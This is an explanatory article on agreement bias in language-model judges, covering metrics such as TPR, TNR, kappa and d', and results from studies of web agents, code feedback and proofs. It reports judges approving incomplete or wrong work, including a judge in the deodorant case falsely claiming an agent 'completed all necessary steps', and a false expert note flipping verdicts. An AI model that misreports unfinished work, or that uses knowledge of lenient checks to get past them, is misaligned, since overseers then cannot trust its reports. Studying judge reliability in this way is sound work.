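# Agreement bias in model-based judges: why language-model verifiers accept wrong answers

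## What a model-based judge does and what agreement bias is

Agreement bias is a systematic tendency toward approval in language models that check whether work is correct. Researchers call such a model a judge or verifier. It receives a task and a candidate, and assesses whether, or how well, the candidate fulfils the task. The candidate may be an answer, code, written feedback or a record of a software agent's actions. Many judges reliably recognise correct work but also approve much of the incorrect work, so their approval is weaker evidence that the work is correct than it seems.

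People use model-based judges because the alternatives are narrow or slow. A script can check the result of a chess game or run a program's tests, but somebody has to write one for each task, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Human readers are more flexible but much slower. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) spent roughly 800 hours of human work labelling 1,019 recordings of agents operating computers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling the feedback five language models gave on 366 faulty student programs took about 200 person-hours.

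### What goes in and what comes out

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used nearly the simplest setup possible. They gave each judge a trivia question, a model's answer and a list of reference answers to compare it against. The judge had to reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".

Jain and colleagues gave their judges more information: the programming problem, the student's faulty program, a corrected version, the test results, and the lines of feedback to assess. In the prompt, they warned the judge that the feedback might be invalid and told it to find the student's mistakes, compare the faulty program with the corrected one, and only then assess the feedback. The judge returned a short analysis and the label "valid" or "invalid" for each line.

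With agents the candidate is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that an agent produced while attempting a task. In the web experiments of Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, the judge reads the objective, a list of the actions open to the agent, and a series of screenshots, each paired with the action that the agent took there. It writes out its reasoning, a verdict (success, partial success or failure) and feedback for the agent. Only "success" counts as acceptance. Their notation, slightly simplified, covers the other arrangements as well:

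$$r = h(y), \qquad y \sim P(\cdot \mid q, \tau, C)$$

Here $q$ is the task, $\tau$ the trajectory, $C$ the instructions, $y$ the text the model generates, and $h$ a simple rule that turns this text into a score, for instance by searching it for the word "success". The verdict therefore depends on the model and the prompt, and most judges have no information beyond the prompt. The judges in *OSReward* were given the agent's text and, by default, its last five screenshots. Some newer judges also have tools. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and open files the agent had left behind.

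A judge's verdicts have several uses. A benchmark may score a model by the share of its candidates that the judge accepts. Developers also filter training data by keeping the trajectories that a judge accepts, then train the next model on them. *D3-Gym* (2026) similarly used GPT-5.2 to check outputs before adding tasks to a collection of training environments. In reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely, the verdict can itself be the reward. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines what a model inherits from a judge that rewards it this way.

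A judge can also supervise an agent during a task. In the web experiments of Andrade and colleagues, the judge checked the agent's work whenever the agent declared itself finished. If the judge found the task incomplete, it wrote feedback and the agent continued. If the judge wrongly approved the work, the agent stopped without learning what was missing.

Agreement bias concerns verdicts on a single candidate, but much of the research on judges studies how they choose between two. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, formally describe a judge that receives an instruction, a question and two responses, and returns the response it prefers. Such a judge cannot approve everything, because it has to pick one response over the other. It can also correctly pick the better of two wrong answers, so its choice doesn't show whether either is right.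 Jain and colleagues asked for valid-or-invalid verdicts because a ranking can hide how many outputs are correct.

### The verdict table

To tell whether a judge accepts too many answers, researchers need a ground truth, a label they take as correct. It may come from human annotators, a checking script or a known answer. Comparing the verdict with the ground truth gives four possible outcomes: the judge accepts a right answer, accepts a wrong one, rejects a right one or rejects a wrong one.

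| | Candidate is correct | Candidate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | true positive | false positive (false acceptance) |
| **Judge rejects** | false negative (false rejection) | true negative |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong candidates that it rejects. The other two rates follow from them:

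$$\text{false acceptance rate} = 1 - \text{TNR}, \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = 1 - \text{TPR}$$

Suppose a judge sees 60 correct and 40 wrong candidates, and accepts 57 of the correct ones and 22 of the wrong ones. Its TPR is 57/60, or 95%. Its TNR is 18/40, or 45%, so it accepts 55% of the wrong candidates. Each rate is calculated from only the correct or only the wrong candidates, so adding more correct candidates of the same kind would raise the judge's overall accuracy without changing its TNR.

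These quantities also have other names. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the medical terms sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (TNR), while Sun and colleagues use "success recall" and "fail recall". Some researchers also reverse "positive" and "negative". The judges in *UDHRBench* (2026) look for human rights violations, so a "false negative" there is a violation that the judge missed, which is a false acceptance in the table above.

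The columns are also accurate only if the labels are. Andrade and colleagues took their labels from the scripts that come with their benchmarks, and found that some scripts for web tasks required steps that were not in the task instructions, such as opening the page of an item that the agent only had to find. When a judge correctly accepts a run without such a step, the run is counted as a false acceptance. The researchers fixed the faults of this kind that did not require a subjective decision.

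### The cheapest deodorant

In one case, a judge wrongly accepted an agent's work on a simulated shopping site. The agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant from the category "Deodorants & Antiperspirants" with the phrase "killer" on the packaging. It searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out.

The judge's instructions were not to assume the work was right or wrong, and to answer "success" only if the agent had done everything necessary. The judge answered "success", writing that the agent had added the cheapest deodorant with "killer" on the packaging to the cart and that it "has completed all necessary steps to achieve the objective".

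Nothing the agent did established that the item was the cheapest. The judge took the word "cheapest" from the task and repeated it as though it were an observation. It also replaced "buy" with "add to the cart". A second judge, with a rubric written for this kind of web task, also returned success. Under that rubric, a missing sorting step probably means failure in tasks that involve looking something up. This judge copied out the product's long name but did not mention that the name lacks the word "killer".

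When the researchers asked the model to describe how people usually complete such a purchase, it listed sorting by price and going through the checkout, so a lack of knowledge about shopping cannot explain the verdict.

The price comparison is debatable, because the benchmark's scripts check only some of the states in a run and pass agents that buy the first search result without comparing anything. The missing purchase is harder to excuse. Sun and colleagues report that accepting an incomplete task like this one was the most common error of every judge they tested.

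### The definition and its names

Agreement bias is a judge's systematic tendency to accept the candidate, as opposed to a single wrong approval. It shows up as a high TPR and a much lower TNR. The name refers to the judge "agreeing" with the candidate, or with its implicit claim to have done the job. It does not refer to agreement between judges, or between judges and human annotators, which the same literature measures as "percent agreement".

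The idea is older than this name for it. Thakur and colleagues wrote of "leniency bias" in 2024 and gave it a small model. A judge reaches the right verdict with probability $P_c$. In the remaining cases it says "correct" with probability $P_+$, whatever the candidate is worth, and $P_+$ is the leniency. The two rates follow:

$$\text{TPR} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad \text{TNR} = 1 - (1-P_c)P_+$$

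$$\text{TPR} - \text{TNR} = (1-P_c)(2P_+ - 1)$$

The gap is zero when $P_+ = 0.5$. Seven of the eight judges with listed estimates, all models from 2023 and 2024, had a $P_+$ above 0.5. Leniency in this sense differs from the gap between the rates, which also depends on $P_c$. Llama-2 70B, with $P_c = 0.66$ and $P_+ = 0.99$, would have a TPR of nearly 100% and a TNR of 66%. Llama-3 70B was almost as lenient when it erred ($P_+ = 0.90$), but it erred less often ($P_c = 0.87$), so its gap would be only about 10 points.

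Andrade and colleagues coined the term "agreement bias" in July 2025. They studied models that read both images and text and that check agents on websites, on desktop computers and in robotics. They define the bias as a tendency to over-validate agent behaviour despite careful instructions and extra computation at the time of judging. That the bias persists despite these measures is better read as a finding than as part of the definition, because a judge whose bias disappeared after one more sentence in the prompt would still have had it before. In October 2025 Jain and colleagues introduced "agreeableness bias" for judges of code feedback, which they defined as a high TPR with a low TNR and presented as a way to quantify the older notion of leniency. Neither definition specifies how large the gap between the two rates has to be.

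Usage has not settled since. Sun and colleagues went back to "leniency bias" in 2026, and *SLMJury* (2026) uses "default accept" bias; the two terms mean roughly the same thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses "leniency bias" more narrowly, to describe judges that reward tidy, well-commented code and overlook defects that matter only when the program runs. This bias can produce false acceptances, but a judge with it could still reject plenty of untidy code that works.

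### Biases that resemble it

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes self-preference as a model favouring its own output, or output that resembles it. Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias even when the judge and agent came from different model families, and also when the judge's input left out text the agent had written.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. It can only occur when a judge compares two answers, not when it assesses one alone. Lukassen and colleagues found that the language-model judges of 2026 hardly change their verdicts when the answers swap places. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one recent model, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

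Sycophancy toward a user means agreeing with what the user has said even when it is false, but in the deodorant case no user had given an opinion of the agent's work.

Deference to a third party is closer to agreement bias, and Brown and colleagues isolated it. They gave judges a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and reached a confident conclusion, which was always the opposite of the judge's verdict without the note. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, it turned more correct approvals into rejections than correct rejections into approvals. This deference follows the note's conclusion, whether approval or rejection, whereas agreement bias appears without any note.

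The usual method for finding judge biases also tends to miss agreement bias. Researchers make a change that should not matter, such as reordering the answers or adding an invented citation, and count how many verdicts change. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests twelve biases this way, including position, sycophancy and authority, but not a general tendency to accept answers. A judge that approves nearly everything would do fairly well on such a test because its verdicts rarely change, so researchers can detect its bias only by comparing its verdicts with the ground truth.

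### What does not count

A judge with a TPR and TNR of 80% makes many mistakes but has no agreement bias, because it is as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one. A judge that guesses at random, with both rates at 50%, also has no agreement bias, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

Counting errors by type can mislead because the counts depend on the mix of correct and wrong candidates. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct candidates and rejects 80% of wrong ones. Given 35 correct and 65 wrong candidates, it will make 7 false rejections and 13 false acceptances, so 65% of its errors are false acceptances only because it saw more wrong candidates than correct ones. *SLMJury* reports a share of 60–65% for its three best judges and interprets it as a default toward acceptance. That may be right, but interpreting the share requires knowing the mix of candidates.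 A high approval rate is ambiguous for a similar reason, since a good judge should approve most of a batch that is mostly correct. The judges in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* accepted 62–87% of answers at their default threshold, but the share of wrong answers they rewarded, 18–55%, is more informative.

Some judges err toward rejecting correct answers. Sun and colleagues found a large group of lenient judges and a smaller group of strict ones, with a few of the strongest judges close to balance. In *D3-Gym*, a person checked 52 of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with four, all of them rejections of acceptable work. The pattern can also reverse when a model writes a checking program instead of giving the verdict itself. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write such programs, and for all 19 the TPR was lower than the TNR.

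## Measuring the bias

The obvious way to score a judge is by accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the ground truth. Accuracy is a poor guide to agreement bias, because a batch of mostly correct candidates flatters a judge that rarely rejects anything. Take a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, about the limits Jain and colleagues give for judges of code feedback (TPR above 96%, TNR below 25%). Call it the lenient judge. If 92.5% of the candidates are correct, its accuracy is

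$$0.925 \times 0.96 + 0.075 \times 0.25 \approx 0.907$$

or about 91%. A rule that accepts everything unread would be 92.5% accurate. If only half the candidates are correct, the lenient judge's accuracy falls to 60.5%, although it treats correct and wrong candidates exactly as before. In general, where $s$ is the share of candidates that are correct,

$$\text{accuracy} = s \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-s) \cdot \text{TNR}$$

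so the TNR hardly counts when $s$ is close to 1.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with the researchers' own labels on 105 responses and found agreement on 102. The judge had labelled every response a faithful description, so it missed all three inaccuracies the researchers had identified. The 97% agreement is therefore no evidence that the judge can catch inaccuracies. But three cases are too few to estimate what share it misses, since a judge that catches half of all inaccuracies would still miss three in a row one time in eight.

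### Measures of error and leniency

Andrade and colleagues measure the direction of a judge's errors with the mean signed error, which they call bias. An acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, in both the verdict $\hat r_i$ and the ground truth $r_i^*$, and $d_i = \hat r_i - r_i^*$ is the difference for candidate $i$. With one verdict per candidate,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i = (1-s)(1-\text{TNR}) - s(1-\text{TPR})$$

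A judge that makes 22 false acceptances and 3 false rejections in 100 verdicts has a bias of +0.19, so its pass rate is 19 percentage points too high. Bias also depends on the share of candidates that are correct. The lenient judge has a bias of +0.36 when half the candidates are correct, +0.02 when 92.5% are, and roughly zero when 95% are, because the few false acceptances and the few false rejections then cancel out. A judge with a bias near zero may therefore still be lenient.

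Their second measure, distance skewness or dSkew, compares all pairs of errors:

$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{S_-}{S_+}, \qquad S_- = \sum_{i,j}|d_i - d_j|, \quad S_+ = \sum_{i,j}|d_i + d_j|$$

If the errors are spread evenly around zero, the two sums are equal and dSkew is 0. For yes-or-no verdicts the formula reduces to $(p-q)^2/(p+q-2pq)$, where $p$ is the share of all candidates that the judge falsely accepts and $q$ is the share it falsely rejects. With $p = 0.22$ and $q = 0.03$, dSkew is 0.15. Because the numerator is a square, a judge that is too strict gets the same positive value as an equally lenient one. Andrade and colleagues read a positive dSkew as leniency, and this reading is correct for their data only because every judge they tested also had a positive bias.

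"Leniency" has several definitions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines it as the judge's average total minus the true total on a ten-item checklist, which is again the mean signed error. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines it as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. By the second definition, the lenient judge scores 60% on the batch that is 92.5% correct and 95% on the balanced one.

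Precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, is what somebody relying on an approval wants to know:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s \cdot \text{TPR}}{s \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-s)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

The lenient judge's precision is 94% when 92.5% of candidates are correct, 56% when half are, and 24% when a fifth are. Precision therefore depends on both the judge and the batch. AgentRewardBench, a collection of human-labelled web-agent runs for testing judges, nevertheless uses it as its main leaderboard measure. The F1 score, which combines precision with the TPR, leaves out true negatives. On the batch that is 92.5% correct, accepting everything gives an F1 of 0.96, while the lenient judge scores 0.95.

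Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that does not depend on the mix, Youden's $J$:

$$J = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

Youden's J, which is the TPR plus the TNR minus 1, is 0 for a judge that guesses or accepts everything, and 0.21 for the lenient judge. If two models truly differ by 10 points in their share of correct answers, the lenient judge will show a difference of about 2.1 points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and TNR, ranks judges in the same order as J. In 100,000 simulated scenarios, Collot and colleagues checked how often each measure gave its highest score to the judge that was best at ranking five models. Balanced accuracy did so 75% of the time, plain accuracy 68% and F1 62%. They drew the judges' error rates evenly from 0 to 1, so the gaps between the measures may be different for real judges, many of which have a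 high TPR.

$J$ has no direction, though. A judge with a TPR of 25% and a TNR of 96% has the same $J$ as the lenient judge. The leniency model of Thakur and colleagues supplies the direction. Solving its two equations for the probability of a correct judgment, $P_c$, and of default acceptance, $P_+$, gives

$$P_c = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1, \qquad P_+ = \frac{1-\text{TNR}}{(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\text{TNR})}$$

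So $P_c$ equals Youden's $J$, and $P_+$ is the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The lenient judge has $P_c = 0.21$ and $P_+ = 0.95$, regardless of the proportion of correct answers it judges.

The model makes the strong assumption that the remaining verdicts don't depend on the candidate, and the paper's own error analysis counts against this. GPT-4 Turbo (2024) caught 98% of the answers that named a wrong entity, but only 34% of the underspecified ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" for Edward VI. A single $P_+$ therefore averages over errors the judge nearly always catches and errors it usually accepts.

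### Agreement corrected for chance

Many validation studies report Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if the judge and the human gave their verdicts independently, each at their usual rate:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On the batch that is 92.5% correct, the lenient judge has $p_o = 0.907$ and $p_e = 0.878$, so $\kappa$ is only 0.24. A judge that accepts every answer in this batch has a $\kappa$ of exactly 0, even though its accuracy is 92.5%.

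Thakur and colleagues prefer a close relative of kappa, Scott's pi. Kappa calculates chance agreement from the judge's own acceptance rate, so it partly adjusts for the difference between judge and human that researchers want to measure. Pi assumes that both accept answers at the same rate, the average of the two. (The formula for pi in the paper's appendix on metrics has kappa's chance term.) The choice matters little for the lenient judge, whose kappa and pi are both 0.24. Raw agreement was much less informative in their trivia experiments, where judges that agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers could still give a model a score more than 10 points off.

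However, a low kappa is ambiguous. As *AdversaBench* (2026) explains, when one label dominates, $p_e$ rises toward $p_o$ and kappa falls sharply, even for judges that agree on the hard cases. For example, a judge with a TPR and TNR of 90% has a kappa of 0.24 when 98% of its candidates are correct, the same as the lenient judge's on the earlier batch.

For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa on its skewed validation sets and reports raw agreement, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK and AC1 avoid the collapse, but they are a bad choice for detecting agreement bias. For the judge that called all 105 descriptions faithful, PABAK is 0.94 and AC1 is 0.97, while kappa is 0.

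None of these statistics, including kappa, gives the direction of the errors. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) also counts the errors in each direction. GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 of 50 responses and too strict on one.

The largest recent audit, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), found a wide gap between raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, on benchmarks where the judge compares two answers. On MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best by kappa, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

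Chance probably explains only part of the gap. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, but at that rate 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.77. Their raw figure excludes items that humans called a tie, so the handling of ties may explain some of the gap.

Their finding about consistency is easier to interpret. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so it nearly always repeated its verdict on the same item. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though the test presented every pair in both orders. Repeatability is therefore not evidence against position bias, or against agreement bias.

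### Discrimination and threshold

A judge can have a low TNR because it can't tell right candidates from wrong ones, or because it can but accepts them on weak evidence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* similarly notes that if scores move after developers replace a judge, accuracy alone can't show whether the new judge is more capable or just biased differently. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of human perception, separates ability from bias.

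Suppose that a judge's impression of each candidate amounts to a number. Correct candidates get higher numbers on average, but the two groups overlap, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge accepts every candidate whose number lies above a threshold. Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

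$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{TNR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{TNR}) - z(\text{TPR})\right]$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) \approx 1.28$. A judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 50% therefore has

$$d' = 1.28 + 0 = 1.28, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 1.28) = -0.64$$

The first number means that correct candidates look better to this judge than wrong ones by 1.28 standard deviations on average, so the two groups still overlap a lot. The second means that the judge's threshold is 0.64 standard deviations below the neutral point, exactly at the average wrong candidate, so it accepts half of the wrong candidates. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies equivalent formulas to 14 judges. The sign of $c$ is a convention, and in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) a more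 negative value means a stronger tendency to reject.

Making this judge stricter moves the threshold and leaves the overlap as it was:

| Threshold ($d' = 1.28$ throughout) | $c$ | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −0.64 | 90% | 50% |
| Neutral | 0 | 74% | 74% |
| Strict | +0.64 | 50% | 90% |

At the neutral threshold, the judge rejects 24 more of every 100 wrong candidates, but also 16 more of every 100 correct ones. That may be worthwhile where false acceptances are especially harmful. But if 92.5% of the candidates are correct, accuracy falls from 87% to 74% at the neutral threshold and to 53% at the strict one. Accepting 90% of correct candidates while rejecting 90% of wrong ones would require a $d'$ of 2.56, twice the judge's current value, and changing the threshold cannot raise $d'$.

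An experiment by Andrade and colleagues shows this exchange. They sampled eight verdicts per web-agent run from Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the share of "success" verdicts into a probability, and used 605 labelled runs to fit a correction and choose the best threshold. Compared with using a single verdict, this method raised the TNR from 41% to 68% and lowered the TPR from 92% to 77%. By the formulas above, $c$ moved from −0.82 to −0.14, while $d'$ barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.21.

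Sometimes there is no usable threshold to move. When the same model gave a confidence score instead, 74% of its scores fell in the top tenth of the scale, and the correction only moved this cluster to a different value. The TNR rose only from 37% to 40%.

The criterion also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether AI had written each text. When the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 80% instead of 20%, the criterion moved toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and discrimination stayed about the same. In the other 24, the criterion didn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts.

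Assuming bell curves of equal width is a simplification. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on 168,000 factual judgments and found that the two groups had unequal spreads in all three. When the spreads are unequal, a $d'$ calculated from a single pair of rates depends partly on the judge's threshold, so a small difference in $d'$ is weak evidence that one judge discriminates better than another.

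### What a sound test needs

The TNR is measured only on wrong candidates, so a test needs enough of them. If 92.5% of 200 candidates are correct, 15 are wrong. A judge that rejects 4 of the 15 has a measured TNR of 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 52%. With 200 wrong candidates and a measured TNR of 25%, the interval would be about 20% to 31%.

Asking the judge again about the same candidates is no substitute for labelling more candidates. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates that the errors in repeated Qwen3 verdicts on one benchmark had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. Researchers can deliberately add wrong candidates without distorting the true negative rate (TNR), as long as they resemble the wrong candidates the judge will see in use. In simulations by Collot and colleagues, the benefit of adding labels levelled off at around 1,000 to 2,000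 labels.

The errors should also be plausible. Andrade and colleagues found that some of the runs in AgentRewardBench were easy to judge because the agents repeated the same action endlessly, or because bugs in the simulated websites caused "page not found" errors and unresponsive menus. They repaired the environment and built a stronger agent, which succeeded on 47% of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a TNR of 47% when judging this agent, compared with 63% when judging two weaker agents (with success rates of 33% and 31%) on the same tasks.

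The usual explanation, that weak agents fail in obvious ways, is incomplete because the TPR also fell, from 90% for the strong agent to 84% and 80% for the weaker ones. The formulas above give a $d'$ of 1.21 for the strong agent and 1.33 and 1.17 for the weaker ones, and the criterion was much closer to neutral for the weaker agents. Perhaps even the weaker agents' successful runs looked worse. A test on weak agents would have understated how many of the strong agent's failures this judge accepts.

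Length has a similar effect, in a direction that may be surprising. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, Andrade and colleagues averaged the results of three judges (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5):

| Steps in the run | Agent's success rate | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 54% | 97% | 41% |
| 11–20 | 20% | 97% | 49% |
| 21–30 | 16% | 89% | 63% |
| More than 30 | 2% | 67% | 89% |

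Long runs were easier to judge because in most of them the agent had gone off task, opening irrelevant programs or deleting files. The TNR across all lengths was 70%, largely because of these runs, so it overstates how well the judges rejected failures in short runs, where they accepted 59% of them. The TPR for the longest runs is based on only about three successful runs. The results also don't show how judges would do on long runs by a strong agent whose tasks need that many steps.

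Faulty labels, like those from the web-task scripts described earlier, can create the appearance of agreement bias. Measured against human labels, the original scripts of VisualWebArena, the benchmark behind the web experiments, had a TNR of 96% but a TPR of only 58%, so they failed 42% of the runs that humans considered successful. If half of an agent's runs succeed, a judge that always agrees with the humans would have a TNR of about 70% against those scripts. Andrade and colleagues repaired the scripts, raising their TPR to 92% and their TNR to 100%, and against these the same judge would have a TNR of about 93%. They measured the low TNRs they report against the repaired scripts, so label errors of this kind can account for only a small part of them.

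When human labelers disagree, how lenient a judge appears depends on whose labels are treated as correct. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, two independent clinicians agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, and all four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician.

A test report should give both rates and the number of candidates behind each. Sun and colleagues plot each judge by its TPR and TNR, so balanced judges lie near the diagonal and lenient ones are easy to spot. The report should also state how the software handled verdicts it couldn't read. In one debate experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the program recorded an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened. Recording unreadable verdicts as approvals would similarly increase a judge's apparent agreement bias.

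## How often judges accept wrong answers

In 2025 two research groups measured the TPR and TNR of a wide range of judges, one on the work of software agents and the other on feedback for student programmers. In both studies every judge was better at accepting correct work than at rejecting wrong work. Later tests, some on models from 2026, showed the same pattern in other settings, but some judges rejected much of the correct work.

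### Agents on websites and desktops

Andrade and colleagues had 14 model configurations judge about 1,300 trajectories. The web trajectories came from an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and completed 47% of its tasks. The desktop trajectories came from UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating computers, which completed 22%. The judges were models from late 2024 to August 2025, and some were tested both with and without an extended reasoning mode.

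Before the researchers applied their remedy, TPRs ranged from 80% to 96% and TNRs from 34% to 78%. The table shows eight of the 14 results. Its last two columns, discrimination and criterion, are calculated from the TPR and TNR using the formulas in the previous section.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% | 1.34 | −1.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 40% | 1.50 | −1.00 |
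| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% | 1.25 | −0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 1.68 | −0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 1.64 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84% | 65% | 1.38 | −0.30 |
| o4 | 88% | 71% | 1.73 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 1.85 | −0.15 |

Four of the 14 configurations rejected fewer than half of the failed runs, and even GPT-5 accepted 22% of them. About 40% of all runs succeeded, so about half of Flash-Lite's approvals and about 72% of GPT-5's were correct.

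The judges differ mainly in their thresholds. GPT-5 Nano separated good runs from bad ones about as well as Flash-Lite did, yet its TNR was 65% and Flash-Lite's was 34%. Giving Flash-Lite GPT-5's threshold would raise its TNR to about 70% and lower its TPR to about 79%. Giving it GPT-5's discrimination instead would raise its TNR to only about 44%. These estimates are rough because the published rates are rounded and pool two benchmarks.

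Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict barely changed the true negative rate (TNR), which went from 47% to 48% on the web runs and from 63% to 62% on the desktop runs. Andrade and colleagues also drew 7,280 verdicts on web runs, and only 48% of those on failed runs were correct. A majority vote can't fix this because the typical verdict on a failed run is already wrong.

### Feedback on student programs

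In a study by Jain and colleagues, six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek V2.5, wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from 69 high-school assignments. Human experts labelled each of the 5,973 feedback items and found 453 (7.6%) invalid. Of these, 362 gave incorrect advice and 91 referred to code that the student's program did not contain. The experts counted optional improvements and redundant explanations as valid, so a judge had no reason to reject an item just for being unhelpful.

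Fourteen models, the newest from 2025, then judged the feedback. Most had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Since even the lowest TPR was well above the highest TNR, all 14 judges must have leaned toward acceptance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher Youden's $J$ than the other judges (0.37, compared with 0.21 for the lenient judge in the previous section). But its $d'$ is almost the same as the lenient judge's (1.07 and 1.08). A stricter threshold alone could therefore explain its higher TNR, even if it is no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

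The judges also often missed the same items. About 26% of the invalid items got past all 14 judges (29% in one of the paper's figure captions), and only 2% were caught by all 14. If each judge had independently missed 75% of the invalid items, about 2% would have got past them all. Unusable verdicts explain little of this overlap. At first 9.7% of the judges' outputs couldn't be matched to the feedback, but the shared misses remained after repairs brought that down to 3.5%.

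### Small judges with a reference answer

The judges in *SLMJury*, 16 open models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, had an easier job because each saw the reference answer along with the question and a worked solution by another model. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each setting produced 64,824 verdicts. The most accurate judge, Phi-4, agreed with the checking program on 89.55% of the solutions when it had to answer in at most ten tokens (word fragments).

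False acceptances made up 60–65% of the three best judges' errors. That would show no lean toward acceptance if 60–65% of the solutions were wrong. So high a share is unlikely, because the two models that wrote the solutions got 95% and 82% right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, although some of the other sets are harder. If 70% of all the solutions were correct, for example, Phi-4 would have a TPR of about 94% and a TNR of about 78%. That would be a lean toward acceptance, but a much smaller one than Jain and colleagues found.

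Instructions to be lenient or strict easily swayed some of these judges. When Llama 3.1 8B was instructed to be lenient and give partial credit, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. An instruction to be strict cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it rejected more correct answers. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across six such instructions when it answered briefly.

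Reasoning at length also lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by about ten points on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K. Its new errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer. The judge relied on the plausible steps rather than the reference answer it had been given.

### Mathematical proofs

Proofs are a demanding test for a judge because a single wrong line can invalidate a page of otherwise correct work. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts with graduate training spent over 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more is a pass. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

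Claude Opus 4.5's average scores were up to 0.18 higher than the experts'. The gap was up to 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if Maverick passed every proof that the experts passed, it also passed at least 22.5 of the 32.3 proofs in every 100 that they failed. Its true negative rate (TNR) was therefore at most about 30%.

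GPT-5 did better on a harder test, though a small one. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes 48 proofs of two difficult problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, all containing critical errors. GPT-5, set to think at length, accepted seven of them, for a TNR of 85%, among the better rates in this section. Neither adding a correct solution to the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts stopped GPT-5 from accepting wrong proofs.

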